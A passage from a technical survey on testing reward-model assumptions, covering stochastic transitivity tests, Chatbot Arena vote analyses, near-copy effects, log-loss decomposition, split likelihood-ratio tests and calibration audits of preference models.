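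Most tests of transitivity take it as the null hypothesis, so a failure to reject may mean only that there were too few judgments. *A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity* (Toyoda, 2026) reverses the hypotheses, so that a rejection is positive evidence that weak transitivity holds. Turning a consistent triple into a cycle requires moving one or more of its win rates to one half. The test scores each such change by summing, over the rates moved, 2k times the observed rate's Kullback–Leibler divergence from one half, where k is the number of judgments of that pair. It rejects at the 5% level if the smallest score across all triples exceeds 4.23, regardless of the number of items.

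In the running example, the smallest change moves one of the 0.731 rates to 0.5, which adds about 0.22 per judgment to the test statistic. If the observed rates match the true ones, 20 judgments of each pair are enough to establish weak transitivity. That would be good evidence of a consistent ordering, but the linear class would be just as wrong. The test needs more data when preferences are weaker. For three consistently ordered responses with a rate of 0.6 in every pair, it needs about 105 judgments per pair.

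Toyoda evaluated the test on simulated data only, with 3, 10 and 15 items and 100 to 900 judgments per pair. False rejections stayed close to 5% in the hardest case. The method requires the same number of judgments for every pair, so it doesn't yet apply to most existing preference data.

### Votes in Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena has the repeated comparisons that these tests need, because its items are language models rather than individual responses. Makur and Singh ran their likelihood-based test on its votes, using groups of 5 to 21 of the models that appeared most often and repeating the random split many times for each group. If the preference model under test were true, about 5% of the values of T should exceed the threshold. For small groups, about 10% did under both the Bradley–Terry and Thurstone links. For 21 language models, about 60% did.

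Makur and Singh conclude that groups of about nine models fit the single-score assumption well and larger groups do not. But the larger groups also gave the test more pairs to compare, since nine models make 36 pairs and 21 make 210, so a similar misfit could have gone undetected in the small groups. Makur and Singh read the 60% rejection rate as an estimate of the test's power. The rejections are not independent, because the splits all reuse the same votes.

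Intransitive preferences could explain the rejections, but so could the order in which the answers appeared. Makur and Singh treated comparisons that showed model A's answer before model B's as a separate case from those that showed B's first. Under the null hypothesis, A's win rate must be the same in both cases. If voters tend to prefer the answer they read first, the rates differ, and the test can reject even if every voter's preferences are transitive.

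Some Arena results do look circular. In Arena's vision task, Gemini 2.0 Flash beat Gemini 1.5 Pro, Gemini 1.5 Pro beat Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet beat Gemini 2.0 Flash. *Cost-Aware Best-LLM Identification using Dueling Feedback* (Gharat, Karamchandani and Nair, 2026) reports such cycles in several datasets of language-model comparisons, though every dataset had one model that beat all the others. These are raw win rates without a significance test, and three models of exactly equal strength would show a cycle by chance a quarter of the time.

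Even if models were proven to form a cycle, a reward could still fit the comparisons between individual responses. A model's win rate is an average over prompts, and this averaging can create cycles just as pooling judges can. Suppose there are three equally common kinds of prompt. The answers of models A, B and C have rewards 2, 1 and 0 on the first kind, 0, 2 and 1 on the second, and 1, 0 and 2 on the third. Judges follow Bradley–Terry exactly on every prompt. Averaged over prompts, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with probability 0.527. No single score per model fits these results, but a reward that depends on the prompt fits all the underlying comparisons.

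### Near-copies

In 1960, Gérard Debreu identified a kind of choice where Luce's axiom can fail. Two recordings of the same piece of music differ in only a few details, so people can agree about which is better even if the overall difference in appeal is small. Choosing between either recording and a different piece is a matter of taste. In *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) looked for the same pattern in 1.8 million Arena votes on 129 models.

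They replaced the Bradley–Terry log-odds, s₁ − s₂, with m(s₁ − s₂), where the multiplier m depends on how the two models are related and is 1 by definition for unrelated models. In a second check that didn't rely on this formula, they took each pair of models with enough shared opponents and compared the log-odds from head-to-head votes with the log-odds implied by the two models' results against those opponents. Under Bradley–Terry, the slope of one against the other is 1.

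| Relationship | Pairs, 2023–24 | Multiplier, 2023–24 | Slope, 2023–24 | Multiplier, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Versions of one model | 17 | 1.37 | 1.28 | 1.24 |
| Sizes within one generation | 49 | 1.26 | 1.23 | 1.15 |
| Other models from one lab | 119 | 1.12 | 1.10 | 1.17 |
| Unrelated | 2,465 | 1 | 0.99 | 1 |

Llama 3 70B, for instance, won 64.7% of its 7,797 decisive votes against the smaller Llama 3 8B, while the two models' results against other opponents implied 60.3%. The likelihood-ratio statistic against plain Bradley–Terry was 177.6 on three degrees of freedom. Correcting for votes that vary more than independent votes would reduced it to 104. The figure for versions falls from 1.37 to 1.21 if all ties are kept. The 2025 release has far fewer votes but shows a result in the same direction (p = 0.004).

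A different link function can't fix this failure, because the curve would have to be steeper for related models than for unrelated ones. Correlated noise in a Thurstone model would produce this pattern. If two versions of a model share most of their quirks, those quirks cancel when a voter compares the two. A multiplier of 1.37 corresponds to a noise correlation of about 0.47, assuming that unrelated models have none. The higher-scoring model still wins the majority, so correlated noise of this kind violates the Bradley–Terry condition without producing Condorcet cycles.

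The failure is real but small. On votes not used in the fit, plain scores put the log-odds between related models about 9% too close to even. Correcting for the relationships barely changes the leaderboard (the rank correlation between the old and new scores is 0.9999), because about 89% of votes are between unrelated models. For those votes, the slope is 0.99, about as close to the single-score prediction as anyone could expect.

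Bakshi and colleagues fitted several more flexible models, including one that can represent intransitive preferences, but gained very little. Bradley–Terry, extended to predict ties, has a log loss of about 1,050 millinats (thousandths of a nat) per held-out vote. The flexible models improved on this by at most 0.2 millinats overall, and did worse than it on pairs of models that were missing from the training votes. For comparison, ignoring the 0.6 cycle adds 20 millinats to the loss per comparison. Some intransitivity could still be present, because the flexible models have hundreds of parameters and errors in estimating them offset part of any gain. A correction for family relationships with only six parameters reduced the loss by 0.96 millinats, but 0.91 of that came from predicting ties better.

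Bakshi and colleagues tried to find out how much of the near-copy effect comes from averaging over prompts. Giving each model a separate score for each of 20 topics did not remove the multipliers. In a controlled experiment, four language models judged menus of three answers to the same prompt. Replacing an unrelated third answer with one from a near-copy of the first answer's model took votes mainly from the first answer. Under Luce's axiom, the log-odds between the first two answers should not change, but they shifted by 0.10 (95% interval 0.05 to 0.16) when the analysis pooled prompts. Within prompts the shift was 0.03, with an interval that included zero, although two of the four judges showed a clear effect. Averaging over prompts therefore probably accounts for some of the pooled shift, despite the result with topic scores.

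Reward models are fitted to comparisons between single responses, often two samples from the same language model, which are about as close to near-copies as responses get. If the Arena pattern carried over, judges would separate such pairs more sharply than one reward with a fixed link allows. Bakshi and colleagues checked this on human preferences between summaries and found a multiplier of 1.17 for pairs from the same model (95% interval 1.08 to 1.24). The effect did not appear when they used only the training portion of the data, and they call the question unresolved.

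### Choices by language models

Some preference datasets take their labels from a language model, so it also matters whether a model's own choices fit a single score. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) tested seven open-weight models on four tasks. The models chose which of two jokes was funnier, which person a runaway car should hit, which city had more people and which isotope had the longer half-life. Each task had 50 items, and the models compared all 1,225 pairs in both orders and in four wordings, with repeated samples.

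Chawla and colleagues ordered each triple of items by average win rate and measured how far the win rates fell short of strong stochastic transitivity. They compared the average shortfall with simulations in which choices were generated by a single ordering and an increasing link of no particular shape. The test rejected a single ordering in nearly all cases. One model, GPT-OSS 20B, chose to hit a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly preferred hitting the old woman to hitting the athlete.

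The violations remained significant (p < 0.01) for every model and task when the researchers held wording and order fixed, so changes in either can't explain the result. The violations also appeared for city populations, which have one correct order, so conflicting values can't be the whole explanation. But with at least 9,800 attempted comparisons per model and task, even minor violations can be statistically significant, so a single score might still predict the choices well.

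Chawla and colleagues propose that a language model switches between several orderings, each internally consistent. A mixture of Bradley–Terry models often predicted held-out choices better than a single Bradley–Terry model, and the mixture for DeepSeek-R1 14B on the car dilemmas was equivalent to 4.9 equally weighted orderings. But for Gemma 3 12B, the mixture reduced to a single ordering for jokes, cities and isotopes, even though that model's choices also violated strong transitivity on all three.

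## Can held-out likelihood show that a reward class is too small?

Held-out log loss requires only one judgment per pair, whereas testing for a single reward requires several, which most reward-modeling datasets lack. It is the average negative log probability that a reward model fit to some of the comparisons assigns to the rest. The loss is higher if the reward class is too small, but it is also higher if the judges are noisy.

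### Three parts of the loss

Suppose judges prefer the first response of a pair with probability p, the best-in-class reward predicts q, and the fitted reward predicts q̂. With every term averaged over the sampled pairs,

expected held-out log loss = H(p) + KL(p ‖ q) + [loss(q̂) − loss(q)].

The first term is the entropy of the judgments, H(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p). This is the lowest expected loss any model can have, and a model that predicts every preference probability exactly achieves it. The second term is the approximation error of the class, measured here as a Kullback–Leibler divergence, and the third is the estimation error.

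Luo, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks*, prove a similar result for neural networks. The fitted network's expected loss exceeds the true reward's by at most the approximation error plus twice the largest gap between average training loss and expected loss for any network in the class. The entropy is missing from their formula because they subtract the true reward's loss, which is unknown when working with real data.

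In the running example, the best linear reward predicts 0.5 for every pair, so its loss is log 2, or 0.693 nats. The true probabilities have a loss of 0.582 on each of the one-step pairs and 0.693 on the two-step pair, which averages 0.619. The difference, 0.074, is the approximation error. The linear class's estimation error is about 1/(2n), or 0.0005 nats with 1,000 training comparisons. An analyst would see only the total loss, which would be very close to 0.693. Judges who chose at random would produce the same loss, but then the linear class would be correct.

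A lower loss alone doesn't show that the reward class is large enough either. In the running example, no model can achieve a loss below 0.619. If judges instead preferred one response in every pair with probability 0.9, the entropy would be 0.325, and nearly half of a loss of 0.619 would be avoidable.

Accuracy has the same problem. Even the true reward predicts only 65.4% of the choices in the running example. Sun and colleagues calculate how often labels agree with the true reward when both responses come from one language model and their rewards are normally distributed. The labels agree 67.5% of the time if the judges' sensitivity multiplied by the standard deviation of the rewards is 1, and 84.3% of the time if that product is about 3.16. *WorldPM* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports 68.9% accuracy on Chatbot Arena votes for one of its largest reward models, after a correction for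 style. Depending on how noisy the voters are, that could be close to the best possible accuracy or about 15 points below it.

Accuracy also does not detect errors that leave the order of the responses unchanged. When the judges follow Thurstone's model and the reward is exactly the length, a logistic fit predicts the same winners as the true model, so only the log loss can show a difference. Sun and colleagues argue that a developer needs only the order to choose the best response.

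### Rival classes on the same comparisons

The entropy is the same for every model scored on the same comparisons, so subtracting one model's loss from another's cancels it. An analyst fits both classes to the training data, takes the difference in log loss on each held-out comparison, and reports the mean difference with its standard error.

Adding length² in the running example lowers the held-out loss by 0.074 on average, and the per-comparison differences in loss have a standard deviation of about 0.37. The improvement is therefore about two standard errors with 100 held-out comparisons and more than six with 1,000. Computing the standard error from these differences usually makes it smaller than treating the two average losses as independent, because two reward models tend to have high loss on the same comparisons and much of the variation cancels. But comparisons that share a prompt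 or a judge are not independent, and a standard error that ignores this will be too small.

The improvement is a lower bound on the smaller class's avoidable loss. It may be an underestimate, because the larger class can have approximation error too. A lack of improvement proves very little. For example, if preferences among the three lengths follow the 0.6 cycle, adding length² doesn't help, because even the best reward function predicts 0.5 for every pair. That leaves an approximation error of 0.020. To detect it, an analyst needs a comparison model that isn't a reward function, such as a table with a free probability for each pair. If an analyst tries many comparison models on one held-out set, some will score better by luck.

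Wang and colleagues made this comparison on real data. They rescored test pairs with a weighted sum of the reward difference and the differences in four style features: length and the numbers of lists, headers and bold passages. Giving the style features zero weight recovers the plain reward, so the two classes are nested. The extra features barely changed the loss on HelpSteer2, whose labels come from trained annotators, but changed it substantially on Arena votes and on labels from GPT-4. They fitted the weights to the test data itself, so the larger class could not fit worse than the smaller one, but fitting noise with four weights can improve the total log-likelihood by only about two nats.

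This result doesn't show that the original reward class was too small. A network with 72 billion parameters can surely represent the length of an answer. The models learned from votes on Stack Exchange's question-and-answer sites, where voters may care less about style than Arena voters do. A fitted reward can lack a feature because the training preferences didn't depend on it, even if its class can represent it.

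### The split likelihood-ratio test

A standard error on held-out loss relies on a large-sample approximation. *Universal Inference* (Wasserman, Ramdas and Balakrishnan, 2019) gives a test that has an exact guarantee at any sample size and can be applied to a reward class.

1. Split the comparisons at random into two parts, D₀ and D₁.
2. Fit an alternative model to D₁. It can be a larger reward class, a network, or a model with no reward function at all.
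3. Fit the class under test to D₀ by maximum likelihood.
4. Divide the likelihood of D₀ under the alternative by its likelihood under the fitted class. Call the ratio U, and reject the class at level α if U exceeds 1/α, which is 20 for a 5% test.

The proof depends on giving the class under test an unfair advantage. That class can be fit to the comparisons used to score both models, while the alternative is fit without them.

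Suppose the class contains the true reward. Hold the alternative fixed, which is legitimate because it depends only on D₁. Take one comparison in D₀ for which the true probability of preferring the first response is p and the alternative's is s. The expected ratio of the alternative's probability to the true one is

p·(s/p) + (1 − p)·((1 − s)/(1 − p)) = s + (1 − s) = 1.

Because the comparisons are independent, the expected ratio for all of D₀ is a product of ones, which is 1. The true reward is one of the candidates, so the maximum-likelihood fit gives D₀ at least as high a likelihood as the true reward does. U is therefore no larger than the ratio with the true reward in the denominator, so its expected value is at most 1. Since U is nonnegative, Markov's inequality implies that it exceeds 20 with probability at most 1/20.

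The proof holds regardless of the number of parameters or the quality of the alternative. A bad alternative only reduces the test's power. The proof does require the pairs to be independent, so taking several from one ranking of responses would undermine the guarantee.

U exceeds 20 when the alternative's total advantage on D₀ exceeds log 20, or 3.00 nats. In the running example, a perfectly fitted alternative gains an average of 0.074 nats per comparison, so it reaches the threshold after roughly 40 held-out comparisons. A real test needs more because the linear class gains about half a nat from being refitted to D₀, the alternative has estimation error, and a total that averages just over the threshold will fall below it about half the time. By a rough calculation, the test needs about 110 comparisons in each half, or 220 in total, to reject the linear class 80% of the time. The classical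 likelihood-ratio test for adding length² needs about 55 in total.

*Randomized and Exchangeable Improvements of Markov's, Chebyshev's and Chernoff's Inequalities* (2023) gives a typical efficiency loss of a factor of about 2 to 4 where the classical test applies, so that fourfold loss is at the upper end. *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) reports that the corresponding confidence regions have radii less than twice the standard ones, and that an even split is close to the best choice when the number of parameters under test is fixed. To recover some of the power, Wasserman and colleagues suggest swapping D₀ and D₁ and averaging the two ratios. *Universal inference for variance components* (2025) describes another way, which is to multiply the threshold by a random number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. This preserves the 5% guarantee, but a second draw could reverse the verdict,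 which is awkward in a safety audit.

### When the class is a neural network

The proof requires that the reward fitted to D₀ give that data at least as high a likelihood as the true reward does. This is easy to ensure for a linear class, because the log-likelihood is concave and standard software finds its maximum. Neural network training is not guaranteed to find the maximum, and Sun and colleagues call it "unrealistic" to assume that it reaches the global minimum of the loss.

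The test could reject a class that contains the true reward because the optimizer stopped early. If training leaves the network 0.001 nats per comparison worse than the true reward, the shortfall over 5,000 comparisons is 5 nats, well above the 3.00 needed to reject. Wasserman and colleagues show that an upper bound on the maximum likelihood can replace the maximum itself. For a reward network, the only bound available without further analysis is that no probability exceeds 1, and the test never rejects with that bound.

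Training the network harder leads to the opposite problem. A large enough network can memorize every label in D₀, which makes its likelihood almost 1. The 5% guarantee then holds, but only because U can hardly exceed 1.

A linear head has a milder version of this problem. Fitting noise adds roughly half a nat of log-likelihood per feature, or about 2,050 nats for 4,096 features. With the running example's approximation error, the alternative would need about 28,000 held-out comparisons to offset this gain. With an error of 0.01 nats per comparison, it would need over 200,000, which is more than HH-RLHF contains. The split test is therefore best suited to classes with few parameters relative to the number of comparisons.

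### Learning curves

A learning curve plots held-out loss against the number of training comparisons, n. As n grows, the estimation error shrinks to zero and the curve levels off at the entropy plus the approximation error. In the running example, the loss is roughly 0.693 + 1/(2n) for the linear class and 0.619 + 1/n for the class with length². With 100 training comparisons, the two losses are already about 0.698 and 0.629.

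Once the curve levels off, more data won't help the class. To find out whether a larger class would, the analyst needs to check whether that class's curve levels off lower. Developers usually get this second curve from a bigger network, but network size is a poor substitute for nested classes because bigger networks also have different pretraining and may be easier or harder to optimize. *RM-R1* (2025) notes that some reward models with 7 or 8 billion parameters beat models from the same families with 20 or 27 billion on benchmarks. The bigger networks can presumably represent any reward that the smaller ones can, so approximation error is probably not why they do worse.

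The most extensive curves come from Wang and colleagues, who trained networks with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on up to 15 million pairs of Stack Exchange answers, treating the answer with more net votes as preferred. The networks saw each pair only once, so the training loss was in effect a held-out loss. It fell roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of pairs. For the 72-billion-parameter network, it also dropped suddenly at about 12.6 million pairs. Extrapolating from the first 12 million pairs would have missed this drop, which is a good reason to distrust extrapolated floors.

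Results on other test sets depended on where the labels came from. When the rejected response contained a planted error or went off topic, loss fell as a power law in the amount of training data at every network size. On questions with verifiable answers, the smallest network did not improve on any test set, the 7-billion-parameter network improved on some and got worse on others, and the largest improved on all. On Arena votes, HelpSteer2 and GPT-4 labels, more data did not reduce the loss for any network.

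For questions with verifiable answers, the entropy of the labels is close to zero, so almost all the loss is avoidable. The smallest network's failure on these questions suggests some limit on what it can represent or learn. But the labels come from an answer key and the training comparisons come from voters, so this difference may account for part of the loss. The flat curves on the subjective sets are harder to interpret, because they could mean that the networks have reached the entropy, that the judges want something Stack Exchange voters don't, or that no single reward fits. Correcting for style put the largest network ahead of the 7-billion-parameter one on most of these sets, so the entropy can't fully explain the flat curves. Even after the correction, loss did not fall with more data.

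Wang and colleagues also tracked how much the networks relied on length. Early in training, the networks were right on 82% of pairs when voters preferred the longer answer but only 57% when they preferred the shorter one. The first figure then stayed about the same while the second rose steadily. In the running example, no amount of data corrects the linear class's treatment of length. More data did correct the networks' treatment of it, so their early bias must have been at least partly estimation error.

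*Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (2025) found that validation loss falls as a power law in both model size and compute. Its networks learn to tell the outputs of different policies apart, so the loss provides little evidence about human preferences. A falling loss also shows only that the smaller models had avoidable error, and the largest model may still have a lot of it.

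Slow improvement isn't a sign of misspecification either. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) found that the true reward a policy gains from training on M comparisons grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where K is the limit on the policy's divergence from the reference policy. In their theoretical model, the learner can give each response any score, so the reward class imposes no restriction. Even so, if every response is a candidate answer and K is large, the upper bound on the gain rises by less than 40% between 1,000 and 1 million comparisons.

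Aouad and colleagues tested the law with labels from a 70-billion-parameter reward model, which guarantees that a single reward exists. They fitted reward models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters to as many as 300,000 comparisons, and the law explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the gains. A network with 0.6 billion parameters probably cannot reproduce the larger model's rewards exactly. A smooth scaling law can therefore hold even when the reward class is misspecified.

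### Rates for deep reward models

Theory does give conditions under which the approximation error eventually disappears. Sun and colleagues prove that for a Bradley–Terry reward model built on a neural network, the expected excess loss over the true probabilities is at most a constant times

B · L · log²(n) · n^(−(1+α)β/((1+α)β+d)).

Here d is the dimension of the embedding, L is the depth of the network, and β measures how smooth the true reward is. B caps the log ratio of true to predicted probabilities, so a single confident mistake can't make the loss infinite. The exponent α, between 0 and 1, is larger when preference probabilities close to 0 or 1 are rarer.

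The theorem requires a known embedding, a smooth reward, and a sparse network whose weights are no larger than 1 and whose size grows with n at a prescribed rate. Training must also come close to the global minimum. No fixed network has to represent the true reward, but the assumption about the embedding is a form of realizability, and the falling bound is not evidence that the assumption holds.

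The rate itself is very slow for embeddings of realistic size. If β = 2 and α = 1, a thousand times more data divides the power of n by about 7 for a 10-dimensional embedding. For the 768-dimensional embedding of the smallest GPT-2, it reduces that power by less than 4%, and the growth in log²(n) more than cancels the reduction. The bound covers the worst smooth reward, so real rewards may be much easier to learn. Sun and colleagues also show that the error in a reward difference grows as the preference probability approaches 0 or 1, and they recommend comparing responses of fairly similar quality.

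Luo and colleagues bound a different quantity, the true reward lost by choosing the response that the fitted network scores highest. Their result covers links other than the logistic, but the analyst has to know the link. It also assumes that the reward is bounded and smooth and that the fit maximizes the likelihood exactly. The rate improves if judges prefer the best response by a clear margin on most prompts, and in the limit of noiseless preferences the exponent is three times as large as without a margin. The improvement comes from how clearly the judges prefer the best response, so it applies to any method of fitting a reward.

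### Estimating the noise from repeated judgments

An analyst can use repeated judgments to estimate the entropy without a rival class. If judges prefer the first item in a pair with probability p, two independent judgments of that pair agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². Two judgments per pair are enough to estimate A, the average of this agreement probability over all pairs. A ranges from 0.5, when every pair is a coin flip, to 1, when there is no noise.

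Between these extremes, A bounds the entropy but does not determine it exactly, because the same A can result from noise spread differently over the pairs. With m = 2A − 1, the entropy is lowest, at (1 − m) log 2, if judges are unanimous on some pairs and evenly divided on the rest. It is highest, at H((1 + √m)/2), if all pairs are equally contested. A perfect model's accuracy is also lowest in the first case and highest in the second.

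| Agreement between two judgments | Entropy (nats) | Best possible accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 56% | 0.610 to 0.632 | 56% to 67% |
| 57.1% (running example) | 0.594 to 0.620 | 57% to 69% |
| 70% | 0.416 to 0.477 | 70% to 82% |
| 80% | 0.277 to 0.352 | 80% to 89% |
| 90% | 0.139 to 0.207 | 90% to 95% |

In the running example, the range includes the true entropy of 0.619 and excludes the linear class's loss of 0.693, so at least 0.073 nats of that loss are avoidable. Judging about 200 pairs twice would be enough to put the agreement rate two standard errors above 50%, which contradicts a model that predicts 0.5 for every pair. With three or more judgments per pair, the analyst could also learn how the noise varies and narrow the range.

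Agreement between judges varies widely with the task. People who chose the more persuasive of two arguments in *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026) agreed only 56.0% of the time. If their judgments were independent two-way choices, even a perfect reward model could predict at most 67% of those choices. *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026) found moderate agreement among three raters of dialogues about dementia care, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.52 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect). *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.71 on a task with more definite answers, where all three annotators chose the same one of four labels for 70 of 100 items. Both kappas come from tasks that allow ties, so the table can't be used to convert them.

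The noise estimate has to match the labels in the test set. In *STATe-of-Thoughts*, a language model matched the human majority 72.0% of the time, which can exceed the 67% limit because a majority vote is less noisy than a single person's choice. Language models are also less noisy judges than people, at least as a group. In *TaP* (2025), different models agreed with each other on more than 90% of 300 pairs, well above the rate among its human annotators. Such labels have low entropy, which would make it easier to detect that a reward class is too small. But the models may share mistakes, and a reward that fits their labels perfectly would reproduce those mistakes.

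All these figures compare different judges, so they combine lasting differences in taste with each judge's own inconsistency. Which of these counts as noise depends on the reward model's inputs. Suppose 73.1% of judges always prefer length 1 to length 0 and the others never do. A reward that doesn't take the judge's identity as an input can't get below 0.582 nats on that pair, but one that does could get to zero. If instead every judge prefers length 1 on 73.1% of occasions, adding the judge's identity doesn't help.

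Sun and colleagues derive the Bradley–Terry model from judges who are each consistent but have different biases, and point out that random variation each time a judge chooses would lead to the same model. To tell these cases apart, a developer has to show the same judge the same pair of responses more than once. The judge may remember the earlier answer, so it helps to leave time between showings and swap the order of the responses. But swapping alone can change a choice, so some repeats should keep the original order.

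## Does calibration reveal a misspecified reward class?

A badly misspecified reward model can be calibrated, so good calibration doesn't rule out misspecification. A model is calibrated if, for every probability q that it predicts, the first response wins in a fraction q of the comparisons where the model predicts q. Held-out log loss mixes the judges' noise with the model's errors, whereas noisy judges don't make a correct model any less calibrated. But if judges choose almost at random, a model only has to predict probabilities near 0.5 to be calibrated, and a badly misspecified model can do that too.

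To draw a reliability diagram, an analyst sorts held-out comparisons into bins by their predictions and plots the observed frequency in each bin against the average prediction. Apart from sampling noise, the points for a calibrated model lie on the diagonal. The expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the diagram to one number:

ECE = Σ_b (n_b/n)·|f_b − q_b|,

where bin b holds n_b of the n comparisons, f_b is the frequency with which the first response won, and q_b is the average prediction. If a model predicts 0.6 for half the comparisons and 0.9 for the other half, and the observed frequencies are 0.6 and 0.8, the ECE is 0.05.

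### Which response comes first

An analyst can write any comparison as a against b with prediction q, or as b against a with prediction 1 − q. Preference datasets usually list the winner first. An analyst who kept that order would find a frequency of 1 in every bin, so even the true reward would look miscalibrated. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) uses data in which the winner always comes second, which is why its reliability diagrams cover only half the probability range.

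*RewardUQ* (2026), a framework for comparing reward models that estimate their own uncertainty, counts every comparison in both orders, which makes the diagram symmetric about (0.5, 0.5). The second copy of each comparison adds no information, so standard errors should still use the original number of comparisons.

Counting each pair in both orders makes a model that predicts 0.5 for every pair perfectly calibrated whatever the judges prefer, because the first response wins in exactly one of the two copies. This is true even if the judges always choose the longer response. Putting the responses in random order gives the same result on average. To show that the model misses such a preference, the analyst has to order the responses by a feature that may matter to the judges, for example by putting the longer one first.

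### Calibrated and wrong

A correct model is calibrated. If its prediction equals the true preference probability for every pair, it also equals the average true probability over all pairs with the same prediction. But calibration requires only that the averages match, so a calibrated model can still be wrong about individual pairs.

In the running example, the best linear reward predicts 0.5 for every pair. The true probabilities that the longer response is preferred are 0.731, 0.269 and 0.5, which average exactly 0.5. The model is therefore perfectly calibrated, even though it is wrong about two of the three pairs. Splitting the comparisons by pair type reveals the error. With 100 comparisons of each type, the observed preference frequencies for the two one-step pairs would typically be more than four standard errors from 0.5.

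*Know What You Don't Know* (2025), a paper on models that score individual reasoning steps, describes this problem in general form. A predictor that returns the dataset average for every input puts every prediction in one bin and gets an ECE of zero. The Brier score, the average squared gap between prediction and outcome, doesn't have this flaw. In the running example it is 0.25 for the linear class and 0.214 for the true probabilities. Like log loss, though, it includes the judges' noise.

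Let c be the average true probability among pairs with the same prediction q. The approximation error from the previous section then splits exactly into two parts:

average KL(p ‖ q) = average KL(c ‖ q) + average KL(p ‖ c).

The first part is miscalibration. The second is the variation in preferences among pairs that have the same predicted probability under the model. Reliability diagrams don't show this variation. In the running example, the first part is 0 and the second accounts for all 0.074 nats.

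Fitting tends to reduce calibration error. If the class allows any reward to be multiplied by a constant, maximum likelihood also optimizes that constant. The best-in-class reward then can't be overconfident or underconfident overall on the distribution of pairs it was fitted to, because rescaling it would lower its loss. Overconfidence on new comparisons from that distribution therefore usually indicates estimation error.

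Misspecification can still move the calibration curve off the diagonal. Suppose the pair 1 against 0 appears twice as often as each of the other pairs. The best θ is then about 0.13, and the model predicts 0.533 for the one-step pairs, where the longer response wins 57.7% of the time, and 0.566 for the two-step pair, where it wins 50%. The class and the true reward are the same as before, so whether calibration detects the problem depends on how often the collector sampled each pair.

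A wrong link can also cause miscalibration, even when the class contains the true reward. In the variant with Thurstone judges, the best logistic fit predicts 0.849 and 0.969 for pairs whose true probabilities are 0.841 and 0.977. With enough data, a reliability diagram would reveal this small error in the link, but it does not reveal the much larger error in the class in the original example.

Calibration on pairs also doesn't guarantee calibration on larger choices. *Calibrated Preference Learning* (Thies, Bengs and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which all six rankings of three items are equally likely, but a model assigns probability 1/3 to one ranking, 1/3 to its reverse and 1/12 to each of the others. The model correctly predicts 0.5 for every pair. But it gives the item in the middle of the first two rankings a 1/6 chance of coming first, when the true chance is 1/3. A developer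 whose judges pick the best of several responses would need to check calibration on those choices separately.

### Calibration within groups

Splitting the running example by pair type is a special case of multicalibration. Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017) introduced multicalibration in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* to detect unfair predictions. In one of their examples, a lender assigns everyone in a poor community the community's average probability of repaying a loan. The predictions are calibrated for the community as a whole, but they harm the members who are likely to repay.

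Their remedy starts with a collection of groups, which may overlap. A predictor is multicalibrated with tolerance α if, within every group and at every predicted value, the average true probability is within α of the prediction. The formal definition allows exceptions for very small sets. The true probabilities satisfy this for any collection of groups, so a clear failure in one group is evidence against the model.

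For preference data, the groups are sets of comparisons. The table shows what an auditor would find in the running example when each comparison lists the longer response first. The model predicts 0.5 throughout.

| Group | How often the longer response wins |
|---|---|
| All pairs | 0.500 |
| Pairs whose lengths differ by one | 0.500 |
| Pairs that include length 0 | 0.616 |
| Pairs that include length 2 | 0.384 |
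| 1 against 0 | 0.731 |
| 2 against 1 | 0.269 |

An auditor who checked only the first two groups would pass the model, even though the second group seems like a sensible check for a problem with length. If the auditor counts each pair in both orders, every group in the table has a frequency of 0.5 and the model passes on all of them. The definition of a group therefore has to specify which response comes first.

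Each group needs many comparisons but not repeated judgments of the same pair, so this audit works on ordinary preference data. It can find only errors that don't average out within a group. Suppose judges prefer longer answers to half the prompts and shorter answers to the other half, with equal strength. The longer answer would win half the time however finely the auditor divides the pairs by length. Only grouping by prompt would show the difference. The auditor should also define some groups from the text itself, because the reward model's encoder may have discarded the feature that matters.

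Adding groups makes the audit stronger but also produces more false alarms. With 20 groups and a 5% test in each, about one test on average will reject a correct model, unless the auditor adjusts the thresholds for the number of tests. If an algorithm searches for the groups, the audit becomes a goodness-of-fit test, and the final check needs comparisons that the search did not use.

Hébert-Johnson and colleagues also show how to correct a predictor until it is multicalibrated, without increasing its squared distance from the true probabilities. The corrected predictor need not be much more complicated than the rules that define the groups. But learning such a predictor is as hard as weak agnostic learning, which is roughly the problem of finding a rule that does slightly better than chance when the class may not contain an exactly correct rule. This can be very hard for rich collections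 of groups.

The corrected predictions may not come from any reward function. Correcting each pair type in the 0.6 cycle would reproduce the cycle. A developer who needs a reward for training can't simply use the corrected predictions instead.

### A test for finite samples

Binned estimates of ECE are biased upward in small samples. If a bin holds 100 comparisons with predictions near 0.5, the observed frequency will differ from a correct prediction by about 0.04 on average. With 10 comparisons, the average gap is about 0.12. ECE takes absolute values, so these chance gaps do not cancel. Wide bins bias the estimate downward, because overestimates and underestimates in the same bin cancel.

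Lee, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *T-Cal*, propose a test that corrects for the upward bias. Its null hypothesis is that the model is perfectly calibrated. For comparison i, let eᵢ be the outcome (1 if the first response won, 0 otherwise) minus the prediction. For two outcomes, their statistic is, up to a constant factor,

T = Σ_b (n_b/n)·[ē_b² − (1/n_b²)·Σ eᵢ²],

where ē_b is the average of eᵢ in bin b and the inner sum runs over that bin. The subtraction removes the squares of individual errors and leaves only products of errors from different comparisons. If the model is calibrated, these products average to zero.

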